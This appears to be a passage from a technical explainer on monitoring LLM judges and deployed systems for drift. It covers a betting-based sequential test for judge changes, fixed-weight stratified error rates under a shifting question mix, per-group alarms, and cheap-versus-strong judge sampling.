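An evaluator who rescores anchors every day and tests for a change each time will get many false alarms, because each test can raise one by chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a common form of this check, repeating a test at the 5% level with every new observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each anchor, bets that the judge has become stricter than it was. After each anchor, it multiplies its wealth by

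1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the stake, set before the verdict is known. The gap g compares the judge's score with the human label. It is 0.5 when they agree, 0 when the judge fails an answer that people passed, and 1 when it passes an answer that people failed. The baseline q is the average gap before monitoring began. A second series of bets covers the possibility that the judge has become more lenient.

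If the judge hasn't changed, no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. With two series of bets, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the wealth. Suppose q is 0.5 and the stake is 1. An agreement leaves the wealth unchanged, a wrong failure multiplies it by 1.5, and a wrong pass halves it. Ten wrong failures with no wrong passes raise the wealth from 1 to about 58, which sets off the alarm.

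A second, similar monitor tracks the product's scores. Only a change in the judge can change the anchors' scores, so if the product's alarm sounds and the anchors' alarm doesn't, the product is more likely to be the cause. But a stricter judge can set off the product's alarm before there is enough evidence from the anchors to set off theirs, so Li's rule is to wait for a fixed number of further items before attributing the change to the product.

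When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When the judge got a stricter prompt, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs with a wait of 300 items, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of summaries. The runs replay a couple of judge changes with different random draws, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would catch other changes. If the product and the judge change together, the rule attributes the change to the judge alone, and the evaluator has to go back to cross-scoring.

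### When the documents and questions shift too

In live traffic, the mix of questions changes over time. Suppose a company's help system gives unsupported answers to 2% of questions about short manuals and 10% of questions about long contracts. In March, manuals make up 80% of the traffic, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. By June, half of the questions are about contracts, and the overall rate is 6%, even though the rate for each kind of document has not changed.

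The solution is to measure the rate separately for each kind of document and combine the results with the same weights every month. With March's weights, the rate is 3.6% in both months. Fixed weights also prevent the opposite mistake. If the rate for contracts rose from 10% to 14% but contracts shrank to a tenth of the traffic, the raw rate would fall to 3.2% and look like an improvement.

Even with fixed weights, an average can hide a decline that affects only a small part of the traffic, so each group needs its own alarm. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even when it checked 30% of the items with a strong judge. A monitor that tracked each topic separately did detect it at the same checking rates. Vectara's results suggest grouping by length, complexity and subject.

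Checking everything with a strong judge is expensive. Li has a cheap judge score every item and a strong judge score a random sample, then uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap ones, much as human labels correct a judge in prediction-powered inference. The cheap judge costs an eighth as much per item, so with a 10% sample the total is 22.5% of the cost of using the strong judge on everything. The sample has to be random within each group. If the company checks only answers that customers complained about, or that the cheap judge scored poorly, it will miss errors that neither flagged. Li also tried using the cheap judge's scores to decide when to use the strong judge. This rule found the decline, but only by checking so many items that it cost nearly 90% as much as checking all of them. A better rule checks more items in a group as evidence of a decline builds up there.

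A completely new kind of question has no earlier rate to compare with. The company can still send a sample of the new questions, with the passages the system retrieved for them, to both the old and new versions of the model and have one judge score both sets of answers. Both versions then answer the same inputs, as the definition of factuality drift requires. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the company can run its control model on old and new questions to see whether the new ones are harder, but it can't measure how the old version would have answered them.
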